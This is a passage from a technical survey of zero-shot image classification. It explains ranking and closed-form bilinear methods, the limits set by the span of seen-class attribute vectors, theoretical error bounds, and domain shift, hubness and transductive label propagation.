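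The scoring rules also require different amounts of evidence to predict a class. With stripes at 0.5 and black-and-white at 0.3, the hoof value must be above 0.5 for squared distance to predict "zebra", above 0.33 for DAP, above 0.18 for cosine similarity, and above 0 for the plain dot product.

### Learning the matrix by ranking

DeViSE (Deep Visual-Semantic Embedding) and ALE, both from 2013, train W so that the correct seen class outranks the others. DeViSE was designed for word vectors and ALE for attributes, but either works with any class vector. For a training image x of class y, the DeViSE loss is

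L = Σ_{c≠y} max(0, 1 + F(x, a_c) − F(x, a_y))

where the sum runs over the other seen classes. A wrong class adds nothing to the loss if the right class beats it by at least 1. Take a horse photograph that scores 0.8 for horse, 0.1 for tiger and 0.3 for panda. The tiger adds 1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 and the panda adds 0.5, so the loss is 0.8.

For each wrong class c that adds to the loss, training changes the matrix by a small step η:

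W ← W + η x(a_y − a_c)ᵀ

The step ties the photograph's features more closely to attributes that the horse has and the tiger lacks, and less closely to those that only the tiger has. Their ties to attributes with the same value in both classes do not change. An attribute with the same value in every seen class therefore gets no training, even if it would help separate unseen classes.

ALE multiplies this loss by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r) / r, where r is the number of wrong classes that contribute to it. The factor is 0.75 for two such classes and about 0.05 for a hundred. As a result, moving the right class from second place to first matters far more than moving it from 101st to 100th. Counting r exactly would require scoring every class, so ALE draws wrong classes at random until one violates the margin, and estimates r from the number of draws.

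Akata and colleagues compared a ranking loss with ridge regression, using the same image features and class vectors. The ranking loss reached 48.5% accuracy on AWA1 and 26.3% on CUB, while ridge regression reached 44.5% and 21.6%. A second ranking loss, which penalises only the highest-scoring wrong class, reached 47.9% and 26.3%. Training the model to choose between classes therefore raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, and the form of the ranking loss made little difference.

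### Learning the matrix in one step

Romera-Paredes and Torr use a squared loss instead, which has a closed-form solution. Their method is known as ESZSL, after the paper's title. As before, X has one row of features per training image. Let B have one row per seen class, containing its class vector, and let Y have one row per image and one column per seen class, with 1 for the correct class and −1 elsewhere. The matrix XWBᵀ then contains the score of every image for every seen class, and ESZSL minimises

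‖XWBᵀ − Y‖² + γ‖WBᵀ‖² + λ‖XW‖² + γλ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The term with γ keeps the classifiers of the seen classes small and similar in size. The term with λ limits how much the predicted attributes vary from image to image. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(XᵀX + γI) W (BᵀB + λI) = XᵀYB

and so

W = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹ XᵀYB (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹

The weight γλ on the last penalty is what allows the left side to factor into this product.

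The solution is closely related to ridge regression. If Y contained 0 instead of −1 for the wrong classes, YB would be the matrix A of class vectors from the regression formula, and everything before the last factor would be the ridge solution. The last factor corrects for co-occurrence, because each entry of BᵀB measures how strongly two attributes co-occur across the seen classes. In the zebra example no two attributes share a seen class, so B is the identity matrix and the correction only rescales the scores.

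ESZSL is also fast to train. On 2,000 AWA1 images, training took 4.12 seconds and accuracy reached 44.8%, while ALE took more than 11 hours and reached 40.2%. The two extra penalties improved ESZSL's accuracy with all the training images, from 45.0% with only the penalty on W to 50.4%.

Recent models have kept the same kind of score. Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, describe one called ReZSL, in which a neural network predicts an attribute vector ã for the image and turns its cosine similarities into class probabilities:

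p(y | x) = exp(τ cos(ã, a_y)) / Σ_c exp(τ cos(ã, a_c))

Here τ is a learned scale, and during training the sum runs over the seen classes. Training raises the probability of the correct class. The model still represents an unseen class only by its class vector, so most changes since 2013 have been to how the network computes ã.

### The argument for transfer

Nothing in these formulas guarantees that a score fitted to horses, tigers and pandas will be right for a zebra. The usual argument for expecting it to be right has four premises:

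1. The attributes separate the classes.
2. The attributes are visible in the image.
3. A model can learn each attribute apart from the seen classes in which it occurs.
4. Each attribute looks alike in new classes.

If all four premises hold, detectors trained on seen classes will find the right attributes in an image of an unseen class, and those attributes will match only one class vector, but any of the premises can fail.

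Attributes cannot separate two classes that have the same class vector, such as the horse and the donkey in the earlier two-attribute example.

An image doesn't always show the attributes of its class. If tall grass hides the zebra's hooves, the hoof value might fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the two squared distances would swap, to 1.10 for zebra and 0.90 for skunk. Word vectors also contain non-visual information that an image can't show, and *Attributes2Classname* (2017) warns that this information can dominate a model and lower its accuracy.

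A model can fail to learn an attribute separately from its classes when the attribute always appears with something else. In the example, horses are the only seen animals with hooves and also the only ones with manes. Suppose one visual feature is 1 when an animal has hooves, and another is 1 when it has a mane. Ridge regression trained to predict "hooves" with a very small penalty gives each feature a weight of about 0.5, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The model fits the training images almost perfectly, but it gives a "hooves" score of about 0.5 to both a cow, which has hooves and no mane, and a male lion, which has a mane and no hooves. Adding cows to the seen classes would let the model learn which of the two features matters.

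An attribute may look different in an unseen class. A tiger's stripes are black on orange, so a stripe detector that relies partly on orange fur will respond too weakly to a zebra.

Correct attribute predictions are sufficient for a correct class prediction but not necessary. A detector for "hooves" that responds partly to manes still works on zebras, because zebras have both. Relying on attributes that occur together does harm only when they no longer do so in the unseen classes, so this reliance is hard to detect from class accuracy alone.

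### Whether models learn the attribute itself

To find out what a model has learned, one has to test its attribute predictions directly. Akata and colleagues did this for DAP and ALE on images of unseen classes. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an image with an attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Method | Class accuracy (%) | Attribute AUC (%) |
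|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | DAP | 41.0 | 72.7 |
| AWA1 | ALE | 48.5 | 72.7 |
| CUB | DAP | 12.3 | 64.8 |
| CUB | ALE | 26.9 | 59.4 |

On CUB, ALE identified more than twice as many birds correctly as DAP but was worse at predicting their attributes, with an average of 59.4%, not far above guessing. This is possible because the ranking loss depends only on class scores. If two attributes nearly always occur together, only the sum of their columns in W affects those scores, so training does little to assign the right visual features to each column.

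Some of ALE's attribute predictions on AWA1 scored below 50%, worse than guessing. This can happen if a detector learned a different feature that accompanied the attribute in the seen classes, and that feature is absent from unseen animals that have the attribute or present in those that lack it. But with only ten unseen classes, one or two unusual ones could be enough to cause this.

Many attributes occur together, and models can learn these patterns. Akata and colleagues compressed the class vectors with singular value decomposition, which replaces correlated numbers with a smaller set of combinations. On CUB, 25 combinations gave about the same accuracy as all 312 attributes. On AWA1, reducing 85 attributes to 25 combinations lowered accuracy from 48.5% to about 45%. Most of the information that ALE used was therefore in groups of attributes that vary together, and ALE could use it without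 recognising each attribute.

An experiment on artificial data by Romera-Paredes and Torr suggests why this harms DAP more than it harms a bilinear score. They gave each class 100 random binary attributes but only 10 visual features, too few to separate the attributes. ESZSL trained on 100 classes was more accurate on new classes than DAP trained on 500. The features came from a linear map of the attributes, which suits ESZSL, so its advantage may be smaller on photographs.

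The same problem arises with photographs of birds. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) notes that "yellow crown" and "yellow belly" often occur together, so a detector for one can succeed by finding the other. Its classifier, APN, predicts attributes from local image features and uses how the attributes are related to discourage feature sharing among them. APN located bird parts significantly better than an earlier method with similarly weak supervision, although its training data did not include attribute locations. Locating parts accurately is better evidence than class accuracy that a model has learned the attribute itself, because finding the belly does not help it locate the crown.

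Newer models still have this problem. Peng and colleagues report that methods of this type often predict some attributes accurately and ignore others. They also found that slight changes to an image could erase or insert attributes in the predictions of all three recent models they tested.

### The families compared

Xian and colleagues tested all these methods in 2017, using the same image features for each and unseen classes that the pretrained network had not been trained on. The table gives their per-class accuracy in the conventional test, in per cent.

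| Method | What it learns from seen classes | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | one detector per attribute | 46.1 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| ConSE | a classifier of seen classes | 44.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| DeViSE | bilinear score, ranking loss | 59.7 | 52.0 | 56.5 |
| ESZSL | bilinear score, squared loss | 58.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| ALE | bilinear score, weighted ranking loss | 62.5 | 54.9 | 58.1 |

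The three bilinear methods are within 4 points of each other on every dataset and at least 12 points ahead of DAP and ConSE. Learning the score directly mattered more than the choice of loss. Later methods score much higher, but the comparison is still useful because little else differs between the rows.

Part of ALE's lead over DAP comes from its class vectors, which can use continuous attributes, while DAP needs binary ones. When Akata and colleagues gave ALE binary attributes, its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 44.6% on AWA1 and from 26.9% to 22.3% on CUB. These drops account for about half of ALE's lead over DAP on AWA1 and a third on CUB. The rest must come from how ALE learns and combines attributes.

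The methods rank differently on ImageNet, where the class vectors are word vectors. On the unseen classes within two steps of a training class, Xian and colleagues measured accuracies of 7.6% for ConSE, 6.4% for ESZSL, 5.4% for ALE and 5.3% for DeViSE. Norouzi and colleagues had also found ConSE more accurate than DeViSE on such classes, 9.4% to 6.0%, using the same network and word vectors for both.

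They attributed DeViSE's lower accuracy on new classes to a form of overfitting. On the 1,000 training classes, DeViSE had the right class among its top ten answers for 83.3% of images, against 71.6% for ConSE. They thought DeViSE had learned a complex, non-linear function that fits little besides the vectors of the training classes. That cannot be the full explanation, because the version that Xian and colleagues tested learns only a linear map on fixed features and still scored lower.

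Another possible reason is the number of seen classes. With 1,000 seen classes, many unseen classes have a close relative among them, and the unseen class nearest to that relative is a good guess. ConSE does little more than this, as its results with T = 1 show. With only 40 seen animals in AWA2, close relatives are rarer, and a method gains more from combining attributes of different classes.

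## What the seen classes leave undetermined

A zero-shot model can learn how an attribute looks only from differences between the seen classes. If the seen classes' vectors do not differ along some direction of the semantic space, more images of those classes add no information about that direction. For ridge regression from images to class vectors, this limit follows from the closed-form solution.

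### Predictions as mixtures of seen class vectors

With the ridge solution from earlier, which Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) analyse in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, the predicted vector for an image with features x is

xᵀW = [xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ] A

The bracket is a row of N numbers, one for each training image, and each row of A is the class vector of that image's class. Adding up the numbers that belong to the same class gives

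xᵀW = Σ_c u_c(x) a_c

where the sum runs over the seen classes. The weight u_c(x) is the score that ridge regression would give class c if it were an ordinary classifier of the seen classes, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The method therefore resembles ConSE, which averages the vectors of the likeliest seen classes, except that here the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

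The set of all such combinations is called the span of the seen class vectors. Its dimension cannot exceed the number of seen classes.

| Dataset | Attributes | Seen classes | Largest possible span | Dimensions left out, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | 85 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| CUB | 312 | 150 | 150 | 162 |
| aPY | 64 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| SUN | 102 | 645 | 102 | 0 |

Of the four datasets, only SUN has enough seen classes to span the whole space, and even there they fail to if some attribute is an exact linear combination of others across all seen classes. More images of the same classes make the weights u_c(x) more accurate, but the prediction stays in the span of those classes. Each new seen class adds at most one dimension, so AWA2 would need at least 45 more classes to span the space.

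Kernel ridge regression can fit curved maps, but its predictions are also weighted sums of the training targets, so they stay within the span of those targets. A neural network can produce vectors outside the span, but training pushes its predictions into it because all the training targets lie there.

### The fixed penalty on unseen classes

Any unseen class vector a_u splits into two parts, a_u = p + q, where p lies in the span and q is perpendicular to every seen class vector. If z is the predicted vector for an image, then z lies in the span, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

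‖z − a_u‖² = ‖z − p‖² + ‖q‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it adds the same amount to the distance of class u for every photograph, including photographs of u itself. A seen class has no outside part, so this term is zero for seen classes.

Suppose the earlier example with hooves, stripes and black-and-white colouring had only the horse and tiger as seen classes, without the panda. Neither is black-and-white, so every prediction has 0 for that attribute. Suppose also that the okapi, a brown relative of the giraffe with hooves and striped legs, is a third unseen class. The regression might then map a photograph of a zebra to (0.9, 0.8, 0), which is nearly right for the two attributes it could learn.

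| Class | Class vector | Penalty | Squared distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Tiger (seen) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Zebra (unseen) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| Skunk (unseen) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.85 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Okapi (unseen) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.00 |

By squared distance, the zebra ranks behind both seen classes, although without its penalty its distance would be 0.05, well below theirs. The skunk can never be predicted, because its distance is always the tiger's plus 1. The penalty also affects the conventional test when it differs between unseen classes, as it does here, where the zebra always ranks behind the okapi.

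An attribute that is 0 in every seen class is the simplest case, but two attributes that always occur together in the seen classes have a similar effect. In the earlier example of hooves and manes, the span contains only vectors in which the two values are equal. The cow (1, 0) and the male lion (0, 1) therefore have the same inside part, (0.5, 0.5), and the same penalty, 0.5. If all their other attributes match, the classifier cannot tell them apart in any photograph.

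The size of the penalty on real data depends on the class vectors. A random vector would have at least 53% of its squared length outside the span of the seen classes' vectors on AWA2, and 52% on CUB. Real class vectors probably have much less, because attributes vary together. Akata and colleagues found that 25 combinations of attributes worked about as well as all 312 on CUB, which suggests that most of the useful variation lies in a few dimensions.

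The class vectors alone determine p and q, and replacing a_u with p removes the penalty exactly. A common correction subtracts one constant from the scores of all seen classes, which treats all unseen classes alike even if their penalties differ. Neither method supplies the missing knowledge. With its penalty removed, the zebra ties with the okapi on every photograph, because the model could not learn from any seen class what black-and-white colouring looks like.

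The brain-scan experiment by Palatucci and colleagues fits this argument. Their 59 training words could span at most 59 of the 218 dimensions, which may be one reason the held-out word so rarely ranked above all the training words. The held-out word came first more often in the longer list of nouns, most of which were also new to the model and could have had their own penalties.

The penalty is not the only source of bias toward seen classes. Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, trained a linear map from images to 300-dimensional word vectors on about 3,800 ImageNet classes, enough to span the space. The vectors of training classes still made up many of the nearest neighbours of test images from other classes, an effect they call pollution and attribute to overfitting.

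### Dot products and cosine similarity

With a dot product, the outside part q adds nothing to the score, because z · a_u = z · p + z · q and z is perpendicular to q. The zebra now scores higher than the horse, 1.7 to 0.9. But for any photograph, the zebra and the okapi get the same score, and so do the skunk and the tiger.

The same reasoning shows how the training data leave a bilinear score undetermined. Suppose we replace any matrix W with W + vqᵀ, where v is any vector with one entry per visual feature. For a seen class c, the score changes by (xᵀv)(qᵀa_c), which is zero because q is perpendicular to a_c. For the unseen class, it changes by (xᵀv)‖q‖², which can be any number. Both matrices fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them must depend on something other than the data.

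In ESZSL, the penalty on the weights makes Wq = 0, so the method ignores the outside part. This follows from the closed form, which Niu, Cai and Veeraraghavan (2017) restate in *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping*. A ranking method such as DeViSE also ignores it if W starts at zero, because each training step adds only differences between seen class vectors. If W starts at random values, its weights along q stay random unless a penalty shrinks them, and they add noise to the scores of unseen classes.

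Cosine similarity is an intermediate case. It divides by the full length of the class vector, including the outside part, so it multiplies the similarity between z and p by ‖p‖/‖a_u‖. For the zebra this factor is 0.82, which still leaves the zebra ahead of the horse but behind the okapi.

Regression in the opposite direction, from class vectors to image features, also avoids the fixed penalty. But it maps a_u and p to the same point, so the outside part still has no effect.

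### More classes or more images

*Deconstructed Generation-Based Zero-Shot Model* (2022) varies the number of classes and the number of images separately on AWA2, using a generator of artificial image features. With 600 training images spread evenly over 10, 20, 30 or 40 seen classes, H rose with the number of classes, even though the images per class fell from 60 to 15. The generated features of unseen classes also came closer to the real ones. With 40 classes and 15, 30, 45 or 60 images of each, the gain from extra images soon levelled off. The generator is not linear, so the span argument doesn't strictly apply, but the pattern is the same.

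Romera-Paredes and Torr changed the number of descriptions while keeping the same images. On aPY, which has only 20 seen classes for its 64 attributes, ESZSL did no better than DAP, which had 18.1% accuracy. Because each aPY photograph also has its own attribute annotations, they trained another version that treated each photograph's attribute list as a separate class, and accuracy rose to 27.3%. The same change did not help on SUN, where they had 707 training classes for 102 attributes. They suggest that the weak result on aPY was due to the shortage of classes, which is what the span argument would predict. The photographs' own lists may also help because they are more accurate than a class average.

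In an experiment on artificial data with 100 attributes, accuracy on new classes rose with the number of training classes and levelled off above about 200. One hundred linearly independent class vectors are enough to span the attribute space, but the classes can differ so little along some directions that noise hides the differences. This may be why accuracy kept rising beyond 100 classes. However, each class came with 50 examples, so adding classes also added examples.

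### A guarantee that counts images

Several researchers have tried to prove lower or upper bounds on the accuracy of a zero-shot classifier. None of the results below predicts measured accuracy on the standard datasets, though one helps predict which classes a model will confuse.

Palatucci and colleagues proved the first guarantee in 2009. They assume K yes-or-no attributes, a separate linear classifier for each, and an answer chosen by Hamming distance, the number of attributes on which two lists differ. The proof first asks how many wrong attributes, τ, a prediction can contain before another class is likely to be as close as the right one. This tolerance is larger for classes that are far from all others. The proof then finds how many training images each attribute classifier needs to keep its error rate down to τ/K:

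M ≥ (K/τ) [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13K/τ)]

Here d is the number of visual features and δ is the chance that a classifier misses its target error rate. With that many images, the model recognises a new class with probability

(1 − δ)ᴷ × P(at most τ mistakes) × (1 − γ)

where γ is the accepted risk that a wrong class lies within distance τ of the prediction.

Suppose a class in AWA2 can still be identified after five attribute mistakes, and δ is 0.001. With 2,048 features and 85 attributes, the formula requires at least 1.5 million training images, over 60 times as many as the dataset has. Even then, the guaranteed accuracy is below 57%, because a model that averages five mistakes will make more than five fairly often.

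The formula's main weakness is that it depends on the number of images but not the number of seen classes, so a million photographs of only horses and tigers would satisfy it. This happens only because the proof assumes that an attribute classifier has the same error rate on new classes as on the training classes. Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, object that this amounts to drawing the training classes at random from a larger population, whereas benchmarks fix the seen and unseen classes beforehand. They also object to the assumptions that a model can learn each attribute independently and that all images of a class have the same attributes, which is false for collies because they can be black or orange.

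Two later results also apply to methods that classify each attribute separately and then search for the closest class. *Complementary Attributes* (2018) extends the 2009 proof, and *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data* (2019) derives an upper limit on the error from the smallest distance between the attribute lists of any two classes.

### A bound based on the distance between descriptions

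Romera-Paredes and Torr instead treat zero-shot classification as domain adaptation, the problem of applying a classifier to data from a different distribution. They combine each image with a class vector by multiplying every feature by every attribute, which gives a list of dK products. The classifier must decide whether the image and the class belong together. Training pairs contain seen class vectors and test pairs contain unseen ones, so the two sets have different distributions even if the images themselves do not. An existing theorem then gives

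error on unseen pairs ≤ error on seen pairs + sampling term + distance term + e*

The sampling term shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The distance term measures how easily a classifier could tell the seen pairs from the unseen ones. The last term, e*, bounds the lowest combined error that a single classifier of this type can achieve on both sets.

If seen and unseen classes have the same descriptions, the distance is zero, and if e* is also zero, the bound reduces to the standard one for an ordinary classifier. At the other extreme, every unseen class vector is perpendicular to every seen one, which for non-negative attributes means that the two groups share no attributes. Romera-Paredes and Torr prove that the right-hand side then exceeds 1, and they conclude that no transfer is possible. But an error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here and does not prove their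 conclusion. The span argument does prove it for ESZSL, because each unseen vector then has no component in the span of the seen vectors, so every image scores zero for every unseen class.

Real datasets lie between these extremes, and there the bound is hard to use. Romera-Paredes and Torr assume that seen and unseen images come from the same distribution, which they concede may often be false. They leave open how to calculate the distance from the class vectors alone. Mazzetto and colleagues add that estimating e* would require labelled images of the unseen classes. The sampling term is also far too large. In the standard form of the theorem it is

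4√[(2D log(2m) + log(4/δ)) / m]

where D is dK + 1 and m is the number of pairs. AWA2 has D = 174,081 and about 941,000 pairs of training images and seen classes, so this term alone is about 9.

### How much the attributes themselves can guarantee

Mazzetto and colleagues ask what error would remain if attribute detectors were perfect. They assume that all classes are equally common and that the class vectors give the share of each class's images that have each attribute. These shares don't determine which attributes occur together in the same image, so the researchers consider every way of combining the attributes that is consistent with the shares. For each one, they take the error of the best possible classifier, and they call the highest of these errors Q.

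Suppose two classes each have attribute 1 in half their images and attribute 2 in half their images, possibly overlapping. In the best case, every image of the first class has both attributes or neither, while every image of the second has exactly one, so counting an image's attributes always identifies its class. In the worst case, every image of either class has both attributes or neither, and no classifier can do better than chance. The class vectors are the same in both cases, so no method can guarantee an error below 50% from them.

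For two classes there is a simple formula. If α_i and β_i are the shares of images with attribute i in the two classes, then

Q = ½ (1 − max_i |α_i − β_i|)

If 90% of one class and 20% of the other have stripes, and no other attribute differs by more, Q is 15%. Adding a hundred attributes with smaller differences would not lower it, because in the worst case they don't help. If the two classes have identical vectors, like the horse and donkey in the earlier example, Q is 50%. The bound is tight in the sense that some classifier's error never exceeds Q, whatever the true pattern of attributes. For two classes, that classifier uses only the attribute with the largest difference.

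With more classes, Q is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program doubles in size with each added attribute, so Mazzetto and colleagues used at most 15 attributes, chosen to lower Q as much as possible. They compared the bound Q with the errors of several attribute-based methods, including DAP, ESZSL and ALE. On real images the errors were often far above Q, most probably because detectors trained on seen classes made mistakes on unseen ones. On CUB and SUN, the errors roughly followed the trend in Q as attributes were added. The errors came close to Q on artificial data built to match the worst case, where the training and test classes were the same.

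The two-class formula was more useful in practice. It assigns a difficulty to every pair of unseen classes. The researchers divided the average difficulty of the pairs each model confused by the average over all pairs, so a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. Across six methods and four datasets, the ratio was between about 3 and 5 in every case but one. The exception was a ratio of 1.2 for a method with only 16% accuracy on aPY. The class vectors alone can therefore be used to identify which answers are less trustworthy.

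AWA2 fits the assumptions least well, because Mazzetto and colleagues had to rescale its association ratings and interpret them as shares of images. A more important problem is that a limited set of seen classes cannot provide perfect detectors. Q measures how ambiguous the descriptions are, while the span argument concerns the failure to learn what they mean, and a real classifier can have both problems.

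### Theory for models trained on captions

Models such as CLIP learn from images with captions instead of images with class labels. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, analyse this setting, in which the model must handle a new task and the new classes may well have appeared in the captions. They compare a direct predictor, which estimates the label from the image, with an indirect one, which goes from image to caption and from caption to label. The user supplies the second link by writing prompts, such as "photo of a cat", for each class. With unlimited data, the mean squared difference between the two predictors is at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

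- **Residual dependence** is how much the image still reveals about the label once the caption is known. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves a lot of it if the task is to name the breed.
- **Prompt bias** is the mismatch between how the prompts connect captions to labels and how the two are really connected.

Limited data also introduces an estimation error, which falls as the numbers of training pairs and prompts grow. The main assumption is that an image would get the same kinds of captions in test data as in training data. Mehta and Harchaoui derive rates for the estimation error from kernel methods, which they do not present as a description of CLIP.

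In a simulation with controlled residual dependence, the accuracy of CLIP-style models approached that of the direct predictor as the dependence fell. A further experiment tested prompts on ImageNet photographs that had kept their original captions, in three tasks of 50 classes each. Real captions used as prompts became more accurate than 18 standard templates at about 10 captions per class, and accuracy levelled off at about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, but some of it comes from averaging more prompts, so it does not measure prompt bias alone.

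The theory shows what to improve, but it does not give a particular model's accuracy. The bound contains an unspecified constant, and measuring its two terms requires images with both captions and labels, which most benchmarks lack.

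## Domain shift and hubness: why images are matched to the wrong class

A zero-shot classifier can match an image to the wrong class even when the class vectors are accurate and the seen classes cover every attribute. Two common causes are projection domain shift and hubness. In projection domain shift, an attribute looks different in the unseen classes, so a map fitted to seen classes puts images of unseen classes in the wrong part of the semantic space. In hubness, a few class vectors are the nearest neighbours of very many images, regardless of what the images show. Both occur even in the conventional test, so neither depends on a bias toward the seen classes. The survey *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) lists them as the two intrinsic problems of the task.

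Either error can occur without the other. Suppose three unseen classes have the one-dimensional class vectors −2, 0 and 2. Model A predicts −0.8, 0 and 0.8 for their images. The order is right, but every prediction is closest to 0, so the middle class is a hub and all images are assigned to it. Model B predicts 2, 0 and −2. It assigns a third of the images to each class, so there is no hub, but it always confuses the two outer classes. Both models have an accuracy of 33%.

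### The same attribute in different classes

Fu, Hospedales and colleagues (2015), in *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning*, extended their 2014 conference paper on projection domain shift. They note that seen and unseen classes have different images, so the map that best fits one group differs from the map that best fits the other. Applying the seen-class map to images of unseen classes without adjustment therefore displaces them by an unknown amount.

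Fu and colleagues give an example from the original split of AWA1, in which the zebra is a seen class and the pig is unseen. Both animals have the attribute "tail", but their tails look very different. They plotted the 85 predicted attributes of each image in two dimensions, together with the class vectors. The zebra images lay around the zebra's class vector, while the pig images lay far from the pig's.

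The plot probably overstates the effect of domain shift. Zebra is a seen class, so its images were used to fit the map, and a model usually fits its training images better than new ones. Comparing the pig images with zebra images left out of training would remove this difference.

This error occurs because the model has learned what a tail looks like in horses and zebras, and pigs' tails look different. It is separate from the limits set by the span of the seen class vectors, which arise when the seen classes do not vary along some direction, so the model cannot learn it.

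The error for a single image has two parts. If μ_u is the average feature vector of unseen class u, then for an image x of that class

xᵀW − a_u = (μ_uᵀW − a_u) + (x − μ_u)ᵀW

The first bracket is the displacement shared by every image of the class. The second part varies from image to image and averages to zero. Domain shift, the missing dimensions discussed earlier and the shrinkage discussed below all contribute to the shared displacement. A large distance between a class vector and its images therefore does not by itself show that an attribute has changed its appearance.

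### Maps for particular classes

One remedy is to fit a separate map for each unseen class, relying mostly on the seen classes that resemble it. For example, a regression might predict the attribute "tail" from a single visual feature, the length of the tail in the picture. This feature is 1 for a horse, 0.4 for a rhinoceros and 0.3 for a pig, and the correct prediction for all three is 1. A line through zero fitted equally to the horse and rhinoceros has a slope of 1.21, which gives a prediction of 0.36 for the pig. If the rhinoceros's squared error counts five times as much as the horse's, the slope is 1.67 and the prediction for the pig rises to 0.50.

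Niu and colleagues apply this idea to ESZSL, the bilinear method with a closed-form solution. For each unseen class c they fit a matrix Wᶜ, and the main term of the loss is

‖(XWᶜBᵀ − Y)Sᶜ‖²

Here Sᶜ is a diagonal matrix that contains the cosine similarity between the vector of class c and that of each seen class, so errors on seen classes similar to c count more. Another penalty keeps the matrices of different unseen classes close to one another.

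The table gives their conventional accuracies in per cent. Their version of SUN has only 10 unseen classes and 200 test images, so each image accounts for half a percentage point.

| Method | Unlabelled test images | CUB | SUN | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESZSL, one map for all classes | no | 49.7 | 82.5 | 40.3 |
| One map per unseen class | no | 57.6 | 87.5 | 44.0 |
| The same, with maps kept similar | no | 59.7 | 88.0 | 44.6 |
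| The same, with labels refined in one step | yes | 60.1 | 89.0 | 48.9 |
| The same, with labels refined gradually | yes | 64.4 | 92.5 | 50.6 |

Separate maps raised accuracy by 10 points on CUB and by 4 to 6 points on the other datasets. Niu and colleagues illustrate the gain with two photographs of flea markets that ESZSL misclassified as shoe shops. Of the five strongest attributes of flea markets, only "cloth" and "cluttered space" are stronger there than in shoe shops, and both look very different across types of scene. The map for flea markets relied on similar scenes, gave both attributes higher values and classified both photographs correctly.

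Fitting thousands of maps is slow, so Niu and colleagues also trained a network that computes a mask of 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1 from any class vector. The mask scales the visual features before a shared matrix scores them. On the ImageNet classes within two steps of a training class, accuracy was 13.9%, compared with 8.6% for the same network with every mask value fixed at 1. On all 20,345 unseen classes, it was 2.0%, compared with 1.2%.

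*Domain-Specific Embedding Network for Zero-Shot Recognition* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses only two adjustments, one for all seen classes and one for all unseen classes, and adds each to a shared map from class vectors to visual features. The adjustment for unseen classes has no images to train on, so it starts as a copy of the adjustment for seen classes, and training then requires a decoder to recover every class vector from its mapped version. Together with a component that separates images of seen classes from images of unseen ones, the method improved H by an average of 9.2% on four datasets.

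All these methods infer how an unseen class looks from its class vector. That works if classes with similar descriptions also look similar in the attributes they share. But a seen class can resemble the pig in most attributes and still have a long tail. A method could then wrongly expect pigs to have long tails, and this mistake can't be detected from the class vectors.

### Learning from unlabelled test images

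Unlabelled images of the unseen classes contain the missing information. *Transductive Multi-class and Multi-label Zero-shot Learning* (2015) argues that a remedy for domain shift has to be transductive, since these images are the only data available for the unseen classes.

Images of one class tend to form a cluster, and label propagation uses this. It builds a graph whose nodes are the test images and the class vectors, and links nodes that are close together. At first only the class vectors have labels, which then spread along the links.

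Suppose the pig's class vector is at 0 on a line and the hippopotamus's is at 9. Domain shift has moved the predictions for five pig images to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while those for three hippopotamus images are at 8.5, 9 and 10. Nearest-neighbour search puts the boundary at 4.5, so it labels the pig images at 5 and 6 as hippopotamuses. If label propagation links points that are at most 2 apart, a chain connects the pig's class vector to all five pig images, and there is no link between 6 and 8.5, so all eight images get the right label.

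Propagation can also add errors. If the whole cluster of pig images had moved next to the hippopotamus vector and away from the pig vector, propagation would label every pig as a hippopotamus, including those that nearest-neighbour search had classified correctly.

Fu and colleagues therefore correct the predictions before they propagate labels. They represent each test image by three vectors: its visual features, its predicted attributes and its predicted word vector. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds linear maps into a common space that bring each image's three vectors as close together as possible. The visual features don't depend on the seen-class map, so aligning the predictions with them should reduce the displacement. The class vectors go through the same maps, and labels then spread through graphs that link each node to its 30 nearest neighbours.

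The next table gives conventional accuracy in per cent, using image features from the OverFeat network. PST is an earlier method that propagates labels without the alignment.

| Method | AWA1 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| DAP, separate attribute detectors | 51.0 | 26.2 |
| PST, label propagation | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Fu and colleagues, ordinary graphs | 69.9 | 45.2 |
| Fu and colleagues, graphs that also group similar images across the three versions | 73.5 | 47.9 |

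Their best version beat DAP by more than 20 points on both datasets, but only some of that gain comes from correcting domain shift, because this version also uses word vectors, which DAP and PST lack. In a separate test on AWA1 with older image features, alignment and propagation each raised accuracy, and propagation helped more after alignment.

Fu and colleagues found more direct evidence by checking the predicted attributes themselves on a dataset of videos of social events. Alignment modestly improved the attribute predictions for unseen classes, raising the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 0.299 to 0.341.

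Self-training is an alternative to graphs. The model labels the test images, retrains on its own labels and repeats. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Domain-Invariant Projection Learning for Zero-Shot Recognition*, build this into the loss:

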